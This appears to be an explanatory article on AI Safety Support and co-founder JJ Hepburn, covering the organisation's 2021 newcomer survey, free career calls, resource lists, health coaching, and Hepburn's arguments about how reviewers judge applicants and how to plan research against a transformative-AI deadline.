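# JJ Hepburn and AI Safety Support: career and community help for people entering AI safety

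## The founding of AI Safety Support and its 2021 survey of newcomers

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small organisation that helped people enter AI safety, meaning research and other work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. People in the area call this kind of help field-building, which brings people, money and institutions into a research field without doing the research itself. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started AISS in mid-2020. Over the next three years it offered free career calls, lists of resources, a newsletter, a chat group and health coaching, while the Australian charity behind it, AI Safety Support Ltd, also handled money and paperwork for other people's projects. Hepburn paused the support work indefinitely in July 2023.

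How much good such an organisation can do depends on what keeps newcomers out of AI safety. The founders had a view on this from the start, and in early 2021 they ran a survey to learn more.

### Getting into the field around 2020

The field was tiny, so it advertised few jobs. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later overview for people choosing a career, puts spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. It estimates that only around 300 people were working directly on those risks when it was written, about two-thirds of them in technical research.

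Someone without a job could apply for a grant, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund within Effective Altruism Funds that supports individuals and small projects, many of them in AI safety. According to the LTFF's *November 2020* (2020) grant report, the fund gave ten projects a total of up to $355,000 in that round, an average of up to $35,500 each, and made a separate grant of up to $150,000 outside the round. Applications had tripled since the previous round, and the number that the fund managers scored as good had doubled. Because the fund covers the long-term future in general, AI safety applicants also competed with people from other fields.

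Newcomers had a few organised ways to enter the field. AI Safety Camp, which put early-career people into teams to try research, had run three camps in Europe in 2018 and 2019 and was planning one in Toronto for 2020. Attendance was free, and an LTFF grant paid for room and board, but places were limited and the organisers chose among applicants.

Much of the rest was on two discussion websites. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. LessWrong is an older site about reasoning, with a long-standing interest in AI. Both carried grant reports, research ideas, job notices and career advice among their other posts. Readers who already knew whom to follow could learn a lot there, but it was harder for others, as the notes in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* show. The interviewer, Chris,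 talked to Hepburn and more than a dozen other people in or near the field in about 2021, and warned that they were not a random sample. Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, thought funding was hard to get without a personal recommendation, especially for people outside the American and British social circles. Richard, a formerly funded researcher who had left the field, called money the biggest barrier and added that beginners cannot easily tell what to study, or how. Another interviewee had found trying to enter the field demoralising and had received hardly any feedback. Toon, whose own project RAISE had already shut down, was tempted to try research but would not risk spending six months on it without getting anywhere.

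These complaints are about different things. More money would have helped Richard, but he still wouldn't have known which textbook to open. AISS never had much money to give away, so it could only hope to fix problems like not knowing what to study.

### The founders and their purpose

In a 2020 funding appeal for AI Safety Support, Linsefors wrote that she and Hepburn, its founders, both had experience running similar events, such as AI Safety Camps. The appeal gives no other details of Hepburn's earlier career. Linsefors describes herself on her EA Forum profile as a physicist, an effective altruist and an "AI safety student/researcher/organiser". She ran AI safety workshops in 2019 at the EA Hotel, a residence in north-west England for people working on charitable projects, and from 2023 she was again posting calls for applicants to AI Safety Camp.

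The organisation had a web page from May 2020 and became an incorporated association in Australia that October. One founder had spent most of the working week on it since April, and the other since June. Linsefors introduced it on the EA Forum on 19 November. According to the announcement, it aimed to fill gaps in the "career pipeline" by giving operational support to researchers who were early in their careers or moving from another field. More loosely, the founders wanted to "reduce friction". The organisation's early website similarly mentioned empowering "people who want to do AI Safety research". *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, the EA Forum's topic page, later described the purpose more broadly, as reducing existential and catastrophic risk from AI by supporting anyone interested in working on it.

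The founders' wording implies that they thought enough people already wanted to work on AI safety but lacked contacts, information and a bit of structure. AISS therefore addressed these people rather than trying to persuade others, such as machine-learning professors.

AISS's oldest project, running since June 2020, was a series of online Discussion Days, each with a talk on ongoing research, an icebreaker and small-group conversations. It held two a month, at different hours so that people in Europe, Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific could attend at least one at a suitable time. A shared calendar listed other groups' events. AISS was also helping to grow a Slack group that Andrei Alexandru had created, which had a channel for people applying to graduate school, in the hope that some of them would end up in the same programme. It was also about to try matching mentors with mentees.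 Third-year PhD students and independent researchers with a few publications qualified as mentors, which suggests how young the field was.

Money was short throughout. The funding appeal was for donations, mainly to pay the two founders' salaries, and for fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal entity. Two donors, one Canadian and one American, had pledged money on condition that their gifts were tax-deductible. By November a charity called Rethink Charity was accepting deductible donations on AISS's behalf, but a fairly large gift that the founders had been counting on was late and had no new date. According to the appeal, a survey of career bottlenecks was also on hold until the founders could be sure of a year's funding.

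### The Career Bottlenecks Survey

AI Safety Support sent out the survey in early 2021. It asked respondents about their current situation, what information they were missing, what would help them, and why they were not working on AI safety. It also included an open question asking for a wish list of what they would like help with and what would make them more efficient.

Linsefors never analysed the results. She later explained in an EA Forum comment that she had to leave AISS a few months after the survey "under pretty bad circumstances", which she said were not the fault of anyone working there. An outside analysis came at least a year and a half after the survey. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* combined the AISS responses with data from two other surveys and compared people in industry with people in academia. The question about missing information had 38 respondents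 from industry and 27 from academia, and the question about what would help had 89 from industry and 31 from academia.

Academics were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects or problems. People in industry asked much more about jobs, internships and fellowships, and about what would look good to an employer. Academics were also less concerned about funding, which the analysis calls surprising. One possible reason, which the survey did not test, is that a doctoral student usually has a stipend already and can often move to a new topic without losing it, whereas an engineer who wants to do research full-time stands to lose a salary.

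The groups are small enough that chance could produce sizeable differences between them. If about half of a group gives some answer, the standard error of that proportion is √(0.25/*n*), or roughly 8 percentage points for 38 people and 10 for 27. The standard error of the difference between those two groups is about 13 points, so a gap has to reach about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the groups of 89 and 31, the gap has to reach about 20 points. Only the large differences between industry and academia deserve much weight, and these calculations assume that the respondents were a random sample of the people the survey was meant to describe.

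Linsefors explained in a comment that most of the respondents were strangers to AISS. She and Hepburn had spread the survey as widely as they could, and she estimated from the times at which responses arrived that about half came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety. The analysis had at first described the respondents as people AISS had worked with before, and its author corrected the text after her comment.

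The survey reached beyond AISS's own clients, so it could describe more than that group. But half the respondents came through Miles's YouTube channel, so the sample leans towards its viewers, who were presumably more often beginners than doctoral students already in a safety group. This may also distort the comparison between industry and academia. If Miles's viewers were mostly software engineers and the other respondents were mostly academics who had heard of the survey from colleagues, some of the difference between the two groups would come from whether people had found the field through videos or at work.

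The respondents were also self-selected, which makes the survey a poor measure of how common any problem was among newcomers. People who had tried to enter AI safety and given up were unlikely to see the form, and people who had got in without trouble had little reason to fill in a survey about bottlenecks. A self-selected sample is better for finding out which problems exist. If a dozen people independently ask for a searchable database of papers, an organisation deciding what to build next can use that information without knowing whether they represent 5% of newcomers or 50%. The responses cannot show whether people would have become useful researchers once they had what they asked for.

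The same analysis provides a partial check from 61 responses to a survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI safety. The vast majority gave a job, internship or fellowship as their next step after the course, and only two said they would seek funding. These respondents were also self-selected, and they answered a different question. Still, like the industry half of the AISS survey, most wanted a position with an employer, which was the scarcest opportunity in a field of about 300 people.

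### Linsefors's replies

Linsefors did not analyse the survey, but she wrote responses to the wish lists. She emailed them to everyone who had replied before 4 March and left an address, then published them on the EA Forum on 28 May 2021 in a post for AI Safety Support. Her responses are blunt, and probably more useful to a newcomer than a table of percentages would have been.

One respondent wanted decent pay, job security and visible results from the work. Linsefors replied that junior researchers generally do not get job security, and that anyone who needed it should take up a well-paid career elsewhere and save. They could later use the savings to pay an AI safety researcher's salary, perhaps their own. On seeing results, Linsefors said that research can always turn out to be a dead end, and that anyone who would be unhappy with that should not do research.

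Another asked for positions with lower educational requirements that could serve as a stepping stone. She replied that this "is exactly what a PhD is". She also pointed to research engineering at industry labs such as DeepMind, where the formal requirements were lower but the competition was stiff, and to the LTFF for anyone who preferred to make their own path. She told the person who wished for academic journals in AI safety that the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, was better than a journal, but admitted that people she respected disagreed.

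In a reply about what employers want, Linsefors wrote that nobody knew exactly what a safety researcher needs to know, but that the most important factor in getting a research job was having one's own ideas and opinions about what research to do. Even internships often required a proposal, she wrote. She advised learning enough to start asking questions, then learning whatever was needed to answer them. She gave similar advice to someone who thought economics had a lot to offer the field but could see no openings, suggesting that they find their own research questions and get in touch if that proved too hard.

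Not everyone thought the field should work this way. In the interviews Chris collected, a funded researcher named Logan argued that people already in the field should write the proposals and hand them to juniors, and credited the idea to Shimi. AI Safety Camp was moving in that direction. Its organiser Remmelt said participants often picked poor projects, and for the next camp the mentors would propose the problems. An anonymous commenter on the interviews saw problems with both approaches: newcomers who take on someone else's project never develop the new approach the field may need, and those told to think independently mostly come up with ideas other people have already had. Linsefors may well have been right about what got people hired in 2021, even if Logan was right about what would have produced better research. But beginners were least likely to have what employers valued most, and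 they couldn't get it from a list of links.

Many of the other wishes needed only a link. Someone wanted an online course with quizzes and tests, and Linsefors pointed to one whose project had run out of money but whose finished lessons still worked, as far as she knew. Another person wanted a searchable and frequently updated database of safety papers. She knew of one that seemed to fit, and a second that was updated often but was incomplete and hard to search. Someone else wanted computing time, and she had heard that Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud gave it free to most people who asked. In her later comment, Linsefors recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents, "something in the range 20%-70%", had wanted help or resources that already existed but that they didn't know about. This is a rough estimate from memory, and the published replies can't narrow it because she included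 only the wishes she had a useful answer to. Even the low end would mean that one in five respondents lacked something AISS could send them in an email.

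## Career calls, shared resources and health coaching

Linsefors could answer a wish list with links because the person writing it had said what they wanted. AISS offered a conversation to the many newcomers who don't know what to ask for. From November 2020, anyone could book a free call with either founder. AISS told prospective callers that the founders did not have all the answers but could probably provide "a better map of the career landscape".

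### Career calls

Chris asked Hepburn about this work in December 2021 for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*. The published notes are a paraphrase, so the wording is mostly Chris's.

Hepburn met an average of two new people a week, or about a hundred a year, which is a lot for such a small field. Most were early-career researchers. He tried to work out who should talk to whom, then made it easy for them to contact colleagues and potential mentors. People are reluctant to do this themselves because "rejection sucks", according to the notes. He could introduce people after a call without waiting for a set round, whereas AISS had earlier tried to arrange such meetings in a batch, through a mentorship scheme with a sign-up deadline of 30 November 2020 and pairings in December.

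The notes describe all this as lowering the "activation energy", a chemistry term for the energy needed to start a reaction. Grant applications are the clearest example. Hepburn used to suggest that people apply to the LTFF, and they always put it off. He began asking them to draft an application instead, which at least got them to read the form.

This might work because someone who dreads rejection is likely to put off the whole application, including reading the questions, choosing a project and working out a budget. Nobody can reject a draft, so the writer can start without first deciding whether they are good enough. A friend can comment on the draft, and Hepburn had something definite to ask about later. Once the draft exists, submitting it takes only a few minutes, and the possible grant is just as large. However, a draft won't rescue a weak project, and more applications meant more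 reading for an already busy fund.

Hepburn followed up after the calls to keep people accountable. The notes describe his help as "thinner and broader", and say he could often give advice just when someone needed it. Toon, another of Chris's interviewees, wanted something more intensive: regular video calls to tell learners what to do, put their progress in context and give feedback. Toon estimated that this would take an hour or two per person each week. At that rate, one full-time adviser could support perhaps 20 to 40 people. Hepburn could reach more people but would have known less about each of them, which can lead an adviser to misread someone's situation. A postdoctoral researcher in pure mathematics told Chris that an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had not quite understood how demanding the postdoc was. The adviser had suggested that the researcher might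 not really want to change fields.

People who used AISS were grateful for it. In the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the July 2023 announcement of the pause, one person praised it for providing "a friendly face" to explain the field to people without connections to its inner circles. Such comments show that people found the help useful, but not whether a caller would have met the same mentor or finished the same application a month later without Hepburn.

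Arkose, a later nonprofit that has since closed for lack of funding, contacted experienced machine-learning professionals and held similar calls with them. It spoke to 311 between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That percentage is better evidence than a handful of compliments, but it relies on people's own judgement, there was no comparison group, and people tend to be polite about free help. Arkose's clients were also further into their careers than most of Hepburn's. The interview notes contain no comparable figure for his calls.

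Volunteers now do much of this work. One commenter on the 2023 announcement welcomed AI Safety Quest as a "distributed, scalable, grassroots version" of several of AISS's main duties. In autumn 2025, AI Safety Quest sought volunteers who could commit at least three hours a week for six months and hold one to four 30-minute "Navigation Calls" each week. It trains its navigators, who are typically not experts in AI safety, and it hoped to find two more by the end of October. Two recruits would add two to eight calls a week, so they could match or exceed the rate at which Hepburn met new people. Navigators are also supposed to connect callers with others in the field, but they would find it harder to match Hepburn's introductions, because a volunteer who is still learning who works on what can't draw on years of such conversations.

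In January 2025, Bryce Robertson's *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* announced a page listing advisers on AISafety.com, a site that collects resources for newcomers. Robertson, who credits a call with 80,000 Hours for leading to the job at AISafety.com, explained that many people who wanted to work on AI safety had not heard of the calls on offer. Linsefors had noticed in the 2021 survey that people were also unaware of other resources.

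### Lots of Links and the Slack group

AISS's own answer to that problem was a web page called Lots of Links. Linsefors started it to list every study guide and research agenda she could find, and it grew to cover communities, courses, advice on doctorates, job boards, funders, books, podcasts and housing. Beside the link to 80,000 Hours' job board, AISS warns that some of the jobs are at companies such as OpenAI that make AI more capable, and asks readers not to apply for them, even for the safety roles.

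Someone updating Lots of Links commented on Jeffrey Yun's post *I’m Offering Free Coaching for Early/Mid-Career Software Engineers* that they had found it by "following trails of potentially useful links". They asked whether Yun was still coaching and, on hearing that he was, promised to add him right away. *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, a post on the EA Forum, called Lots of Links "great" but regretted that readers couldn't comment on the page to suggest more entries or share reflections.

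The page continued after the organisation's other support work stopped. Linsefors describes it as "sporadically maintained" by herself and gives the date of its last update as 13 December 2024. It still had an entry reading "AI Safety Support (AISS) – that's us!" then, seventeen months after Hepburn announced the pause. She recommends the page for looking up something specific, and suggests that newcomers who feel overwhelmed contact AI Safety Quest or stick to the highlighted links. This is sensible advice, because a list of several hundred items is most useful to people who already know roughly what they need, and the newcomers Hepburn spoke to often didn't.

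AISafety.com has had the same difficulty. According to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the old site "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user", and many regular visitors knew of only one or two of its ten resource pages. The team redesigned the homepage to direct people to the pages most relevant to them. A commenter from AI Safety Quest said its navigators shared the site more than any other resource and that about a third of their calls could be a guided tour of it, which suggests that some people still need help using even a well-organised list.

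The site is maintained more regularly than Lots of Links. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* sets out a minimum schedule that includes checking application deadlines every two weeks, testing some pages for broken links monthly and others quarterly, and reviewing one guide in full every six months. This upkeep matters because a newcomer who follows a dead link or misses a deadline may not come back.

The AI Alignment Slack, which AISS had helped to grow, kept people in touch between events. It had channels for finding study partners, introductions and particular research topics, and members later used another channel to post job openings. In July 2023 a user asked whether the group would continue. Someone, evidently Hepburn, replied that it had no need to close, that moderation had not been much of a burden, although it could have been better, and that someone else should take ownership.

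The Slack continued. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory for AISafety.com stored in May 2026, lists it as the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety and rates it "very active", a loose rating that dozens of other groups in the directory share. Members supply most of what a chat group offers, so the Slack was the AISS service that could most easily do without paid staff. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support Talent Survey* includes a copy of the AISS homepage from 20 March 2026, when the page offered only an invitation to the Slack and a link to the resource list.

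### aisafety.training and the newsletters

During the career calls, AISS relied on an internal list of training programmes, conferences and other events. It put a version online in January 2023. AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* explains that this was meant to make people less dependent on word of mouth for finding opportunities to apply for. Visitors could see application deadlines, a timeline of programmes and a full table, and report omissions through a form. Organisers could also use the timeline to avoid scheduling clashes. AISS asked for volunteers to spend a few hours a week looking for announcements, and coordinated the work through the online chat server of Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds and maintains websites for the field.

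Publishing the list took little extra work, since AISS had to keep it up to date for the calls anyway. People could then benefit from what its advisers knew without having to speak to AISS. On a call, though, an adviser could also help someone work out which of two programmes would suit them, or persuade them to apply, which a public table cannot do.

AISS also sent a monthly newsletter with reminders of upcoming events. The training site later offered automatic daily or weekly emails about new or changed entries. Its maintainers eventually merged these with the emails from a companion events site into one weekly newsletter. AISafety.com now has a combined directory as well.

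That newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), was still appearing in June 2026. Its 29 May issue listed eight new events and no new training programmes, and the next, on 5 June, listed five events and twelve programmes. The programmes ranged from an eight-day bootcamp in the south-east of England to a three-month fellowship in applied mathematics in London. Enrolment for one course closed on 7 June, two days after the email, and for another on 12 June, so a monthly newsletter could easily have missed both. The length of these lists also shows how much the field had grown since 2020, when beginners had few programmes to choose from.

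### Health coaching

The postdoctoral researcher who had felt misunderstood by a careers adviser also suggested to Chris that people trying to enter the field could use a mental health referral system. AISS never offered exactly that, but it did pay for a coach, Shay, who was already giving free health coaching to people working on AI safety. She partnered with AISS after a donation made it possible, which let her take on many more clients.

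Clients began with a 15-minute introductory call and could then have continuing sessions, both free. Shay helped with habits affecting areas including sleep, stress, energy, focus, motivation, nutrition, exercise and desk set-up. She hoped that better physical and mental health would make her clients more productive, so the coaching was also a way to support research. According to the disclaimer, she was not a doctor, and the sessions were not meant to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any condition. She offered guidance, information and some accountability, much as Hepburn did for careers.

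Her announcement includes three testimonials. One client said her questions brought clarity and led to clear next steps. Another had experienced fatigue and joint problems for about two years and made almost no progress with doctors, but now felt they had "a solid grasp" of what was wrong. The third praised her help with chronic knee pain. The last two describe medical complaints, which seems slightly at odds with the disclaimer.

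None of this is evidence that the coaching improved anyone's health. Coaches naturally publish their happiest clients' comments. Pain and fatigue also come and go, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would feel better months later whatever they did. To measure the coaching's effect, AISS would have needed to make a comparison, for instance between people who started at once and people who had to wait. That would have been a lot to ask of a small free service, but without it the testimonials are good evidence only that some clients valued the sessions.

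There is better evidence that people in this kind of work are under strain. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, discussed a survey by his team. It found that 59% of respondents had experienced some burnout and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the work's psychological difficulties. The most common complaint was trouble switching off, reported by 68%, and 52% said such problems did at least moderate harm to their productivity. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

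Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, puts the sample at about 80 people, while Greenberg says 60 to 110, depending on the question. The respondents worked on several causes, including animal welfare and building the effective altruism community, so the figures don't cover AI safety alone. With 80 respondents, the sampling margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger worry, as it was with the 2021 survey, and here it probably inflates the figures. Respondents also picked their difficulties from a list, which probably led them to report more than they would have in answer to an open question.

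Even if the figures are right, early-career academics report much the same. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The distress may therefore come mostly from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and less from contemplating human extinction. One reply is that academia is known for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded, so similar rates of distress would suggest that the subject itself causes some of it.

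That reply assumes that people in AI safety have secure jobs, and many don't. People who run training programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, while a 2025 estimate put the full-time staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100. The second figure is probably too low, and the two aren't directly comparable, since one counts places over a year and the other counts posts at a given time. Still, a good part of the field evidently moves from one short fellowship or grant to the next. The comparison with academics therefore seems fair, although the surveys asked different questions and can't show how much of the strain comes from the subject.

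The right kind of help depends on the cause. Advice on sleep may make an insecure year easier to bear, but it won't produce a job, and for some people a career call or an introduction may do more for their health. Some of Greenberg's respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. A shortage of coaches doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Shay advertised "plenty of availability", and another coach, after nearly five years of practice, could recall only about a dozen enquiries from the effective altruism community outside its conferences, fewer than half of which led to formal coaching. People put off asking for this kind of help too, so they may need the sort of prompting that Hepburn gave grant applicants.

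## Hepburn's arguments on judging applicants and planning research

Hepburn could persuade a nervous caller to finish a grant application, but he doubted that reviewers were good at judging from it what the caller was capable of. He gave his reasons to Chris in December 2021, for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, and again the next month in *The Application is not the Applicant* (2022), a short EA Forum post.

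### Why reviewers turn good people away

Hepburn argues that an expert needs a long time to judge whether someone could do good research, and that applications nearly always grow faster than an organisation's capacity to read them. Reviewers therefore rely on things they can check quickly, such as degrees. In a comment under the interviews, he wrote that people use credentials because they are easy to assess and everyone understands them, not because they are good signals.

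Reviewers also fear accepting an unsuitable applicant (a false positive) more than rejecting a suitable one (a false negative). Colleagues can see a false positive, and whoever made the decision has to justify it. A false negative usually has no consequences for the reviewer, because the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody finds out what they would have done. As Hepburn described it, reviewers therefore have an incentive to aim for high precision (most accepted applicants are suitable), not high recall (most suitable applicants are accepted).

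Suppose that 200 people apply for ten places and that 40 of them would do the job well. If the reviewers choose nine of those 40 and one unsuitable person, their precision is 9/10, or 90%, and their recall is 9/40, or about 23%. Of the 190 people they reject, 31 are suitable. Before the decision, an applicant picked at random had a 20% chance of being suitable. Acceptance raises that chance to 90%, but rejection lowers it only to 16%. So Hepburn told applicants not to read much into a rejection, and in his own letters he tried to write "your application was not" instead of "you were not".

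Timid reviewers cause little of the loss in this example, because even perfect reviewers with ten places to fill would turn away 30 suitable people. Fear of false positives adds to the loss when it leads an organisation to leave a place empty or choose a safe candidate over a promising one.

Hepburn thought applications undersold people far more often than they exaggerated, though he had also met candidates who disappointed at interview. When AISS was hiring in 2021, he offered a conversation to everyone who had not reached the interview stage. He concluded that some of them would easily have been among the top few if their applications had represented them better. One had written that they belonged to a group that they had in fact founded. Another had assumed that he would look them up on Google.

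The same reviewer changed his mind about the same people, which is decent evidence that application forms leave out information. It is weaker evidence about who would have done the job well, because Hepburn gives no numbers, people who accept a feedback call are probably keener than average, and a pleasant conversation can also mislead an employer.

Some capable people have no credentials to list on an application. Hepburn observed that nobody can write "I read Less Wrong a lot" on one. The usual way to get credentials is an undergraduate degree, a master's in machine learning and then a doctorate, and admission to each stage depends partly on the prestige of the one before. Hepburn gave the example of a candidate who comes 53rd for 50 places. That person may be no worse than the one who came 50th, but the next reviewer will see a well-known programme on only one of their CVs. A gap of three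 places, perhaps caused by who happened to read the forms, can then affect every later application.

Applicants may also give up. Hepburn knew people who had received no feedback from the LTFF and would not apply again. Rejections can also discourage people other than the applicant. In a later comment, Hepburn described a funder that rejects a project because a better version might come along. Someone planning that better version hears about the rejection, assumes that funders don't want such projects, and drops the idea.

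Hepburn advised applicants to assume that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy" and to study guides written for people who review applications. In *Uncommon career advice*, a later set of notes, he urged people to apply more often than they thought worthwhile, because they would probably gain more from the practice than from a few extra hours of study. He also suggested that first-year undergraduates draft applications for jobs they might want years later, to find out what they lacked.

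A commenter on the 2022 post observed that the post treats the review process as something applicants must adapt to. If there are 50 places, a clearer application can move someone from 53rd to 48th, but someone else then loses a place. The field gains only if the new ranking is more accurate.

### Making room for more researchers

Hepburn suggested to Chris that someone could try to increase the number of places by asking the major organisations why they weren't twice as big, and by continuing to pursue the question. He suspected that money wasn't the limit, and wondered about structural causes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute's position inside the University of Oxford. Chris thought it would be worth asking even if the answers were easy to guess, so that everyone would know them.

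He also considered funding researchers below the usual standard while keeping them apart so that they didn't "pull the community down". They could work from home or in a separate office. He compared this to a university library that reserves one level for graduate students because the undergraduates mess around. He liked AI Safety Camp partly because it was already fairly isolated. But he warned against judging people too firmly on their performance there, since a good participant could be stuck with a doomed project or a weak team.

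This proposal is hard to reconcile with his doubts about selection. If reviewers often misjudge people, some of those in the separate office will be strong researchers, and isolation makes others less likely to notice their ability. The weaker ones would get less help than their colleagues, even though they need more. The proposal would protect established researchers' time, which may be reason enough to try it, but people in the separate office would need a way to move out of it.

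Another of Chris's interviewees, who was anonymous, thought weak researchers were the wrong thing to worry about. Removing the bottom 5% would remove only about ten people, and the field was short of thousands. The interviewee argued that anyone who could understand the concepts and was willing to try should get funding, and that $10 billion would pay for 166,666 years of work at $60,000 a year. A reader who asked about the $10 billion was told it was an estimate of all the money the effective altruism movement might have access to. AI safety organisations had far less. The calculation also leaves out the cost of supervising so many people.

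A commenter objected to Hepburn's description of the long route through a doctorate. The commenter wrote that using a doctorate as a filter might be fine for people who would work under a lead researcher in machine learning, but was "totally insane" for deciding who gets food and housing while they attempt very difficult problems in a field without an agreed framework. Hepburn replied that he wasn't sure what he had been trying to say, and had probably meant the PhD as an example of a path to credentials. He didn't think a PhD was necessary or that university credentials should be the filter, and he called universities "incredibly inefficient" at providing either competence or a signal of it.

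The commenter welcomed this and went further, arguing that if funders use credentials at all, young people with unusual ideas will conclude that there is no money for them. Funders should therefore be more willing to reject someone with a PhD and boring ideas. The two largely agreed about the problem, but a funder who ignores degrees has to judge the ideas directly, which is the laborious work that degrees let funders avoid.

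### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new researchers, came close to answering Hepburn's question about size. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that the main obstacle for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Some larger organisations also had internal limits on headcount.

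This makes the fear of false positives look more reasonable than it does in Hepburn's account. An unsuitable recruit takes up supervision time that a better recruit could have used. MATS Research found that employers therefore want people who need little supervision, which puts anyone still learning at a disadvantage.

Its findings also suggest that degrees are no longer the most important signal, if they ever were. Employers give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. This is hardly better for outsiders, because a person can earn a doctorate without knowing anyone in AI safety but can't get this kind of reference without such contacts. People usually get one through a fellowship, where a mentor sees their work over several months.

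*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring and reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each. Even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance. If a programme accepts 60 of 2,000 applicants, the difference between the 60th- and 63rd-ranked applicants is probably too small for such methods to detect.

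The same review reports that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This is the best evidence for Hepburn's claim about false positives, because competition for places can't explain why some stay empty. Another explanation is that too few applicants were good enough. The review suggests this for some governance fellowships. It also says that general operational jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, though employers who are too strict would report the same thing.

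A programme could tell these explanations apart by following the people it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted. If both groups did equally good work when given similar opportunities, the reviewers' distinctions near the threshold would be of little use. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but that figure doesn't measure how many good applicants MATS turned down.

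Hepburn's belief that applications mostly undersell people may be out of date. Applicants now use language models to help them write, and recruiters interviewed in 2026 described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be authentic. Some candidates could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. If polished writing no longer distinguishes applicants, employers have more reason to rely on references.

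80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from 2025, is more encouraging for people without a doctorate. It surveyed 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. Several said that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a short course or fellowship to be ready for hiring. They also strongly recommended publishing work, such as projects and blog posts. Published work gives Hepburn's LessWrong reader something to show an employer, provided they can afford to do it unpaid.

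Employers and funders still disagree about feedback. *Grantmakers should give more feedback* recounts the opposing argument from Linch, a grantmaker, that detailed comments, especially to rejected applicants, are rarely worth the grantmaker's time. That may be true for the grantmaker, but a job applicant commenting on *Rethinking application feedback* pointed out that organisations benefit from a large applicant pool and a strict filter, while candidates spend months on applications without learning why they failed.

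Linsefors wrote in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* (2023) that she found it easy to explain a rejection when comparing each applicant with a set standard, because she had to know the reason before she could finish the assessment. For competitions for limited places, she instead recommended general feedback on how competitive the round had been and what it took to get in. *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants* describes a recruiter who did something similar, sending one email of general advice to everyone rejected early in a hiring round. Several candidates replied that they appreciated it.

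A rejection can help an applicant if the employer follows it up. According to *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online Team*, some candidates rejected by the Centre for Effective Altruism later got contract work there, or grants that the recruiter had recommended. These cases were chosen because they turned out well, but they show that an early rejection does not have to count against someone if the reviewer passes on what they learned.

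Hepburn proposed an AI safety fund that would take applications in fixed rounds instead of on a rolling basis. Applications and donations would open together and close after 90 days, so the fund would know its budget and could rank the applicants against each other. It would publish how much money people had asked for and how much it had given out, so rejected applicants could see whether a shortage of money was to blame. A grantmaker replied that some of the most valuable grants need very quick decisions, and that applications vary greatly in how long they take to assess. Hepburn accepted that his fund would not suit urgent cases and thought other funders should serve them. By Linsefors's reasoning, fixed rounds would also make individual feedback harder.

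None of this greatly reduces the resources needed to assess applicants, the problem Hepburn started with. Some organisations suggested to MATS Research that four-week work trials could screen four to five times as many candidates as the current three-month fellowships, though they would produce less research. Others wanted longer trials, because three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A short trial would at least give people without connections a chance to show their work to someone whose opinion employers trust.

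### Planning for an early deadline

In August 2021, Hepburn published a calculation on LessWrong which implied that newcomers might not have time for a degree, a master's and a doctorate, which together take most of a decade. The calculation concerned the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

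Hepburn assumed a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2051 and a 10% chance by 2036. Planning to finish by 2051, the median date that people usually quote, would leave an even chance of being too late. He compared the task to building Noah's ark, which had to be ready before the rain, and so took 2036 as the deadline for having a solution in use. He allowed five years to get from a "whiteboard solution", the first sketch of an idea that works, to a finished system, which moved the deadline for the sketch to 2031. To account for the planning fallacy, the tendency of projects to take longer than planned, he halved the ten years that remained and set a target of 2026.

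The calculation can be written as

*target* = *now* + *f* × (*deadline* − *implementation* − *now*)

where *f* is the fraction of the available time that the plan may use. With Hepburn's numbers this is 2021 + ½ × (2036 − 5 − 2021) = 2026. If the deadline is the median instead and everything else stays the same, the target becomes 2021 + ½ × (2051 − 5 − 2021), or about the middle of 2033. Dropping the five years for implementation moves it only to the middle of 2028, and dropping the halving moves it to 2031. The choice of the 10% point therefore matters most. It depends on how much risk of being late someone will accept, so two people with identical forecasts could reasonably end up with targets seven years apart.

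Hepburn said he had picked the numbers to make the demonstration easier, and that better models probably existed. As of 2026, there is no whiteboard solution, and methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems are still imperfect.

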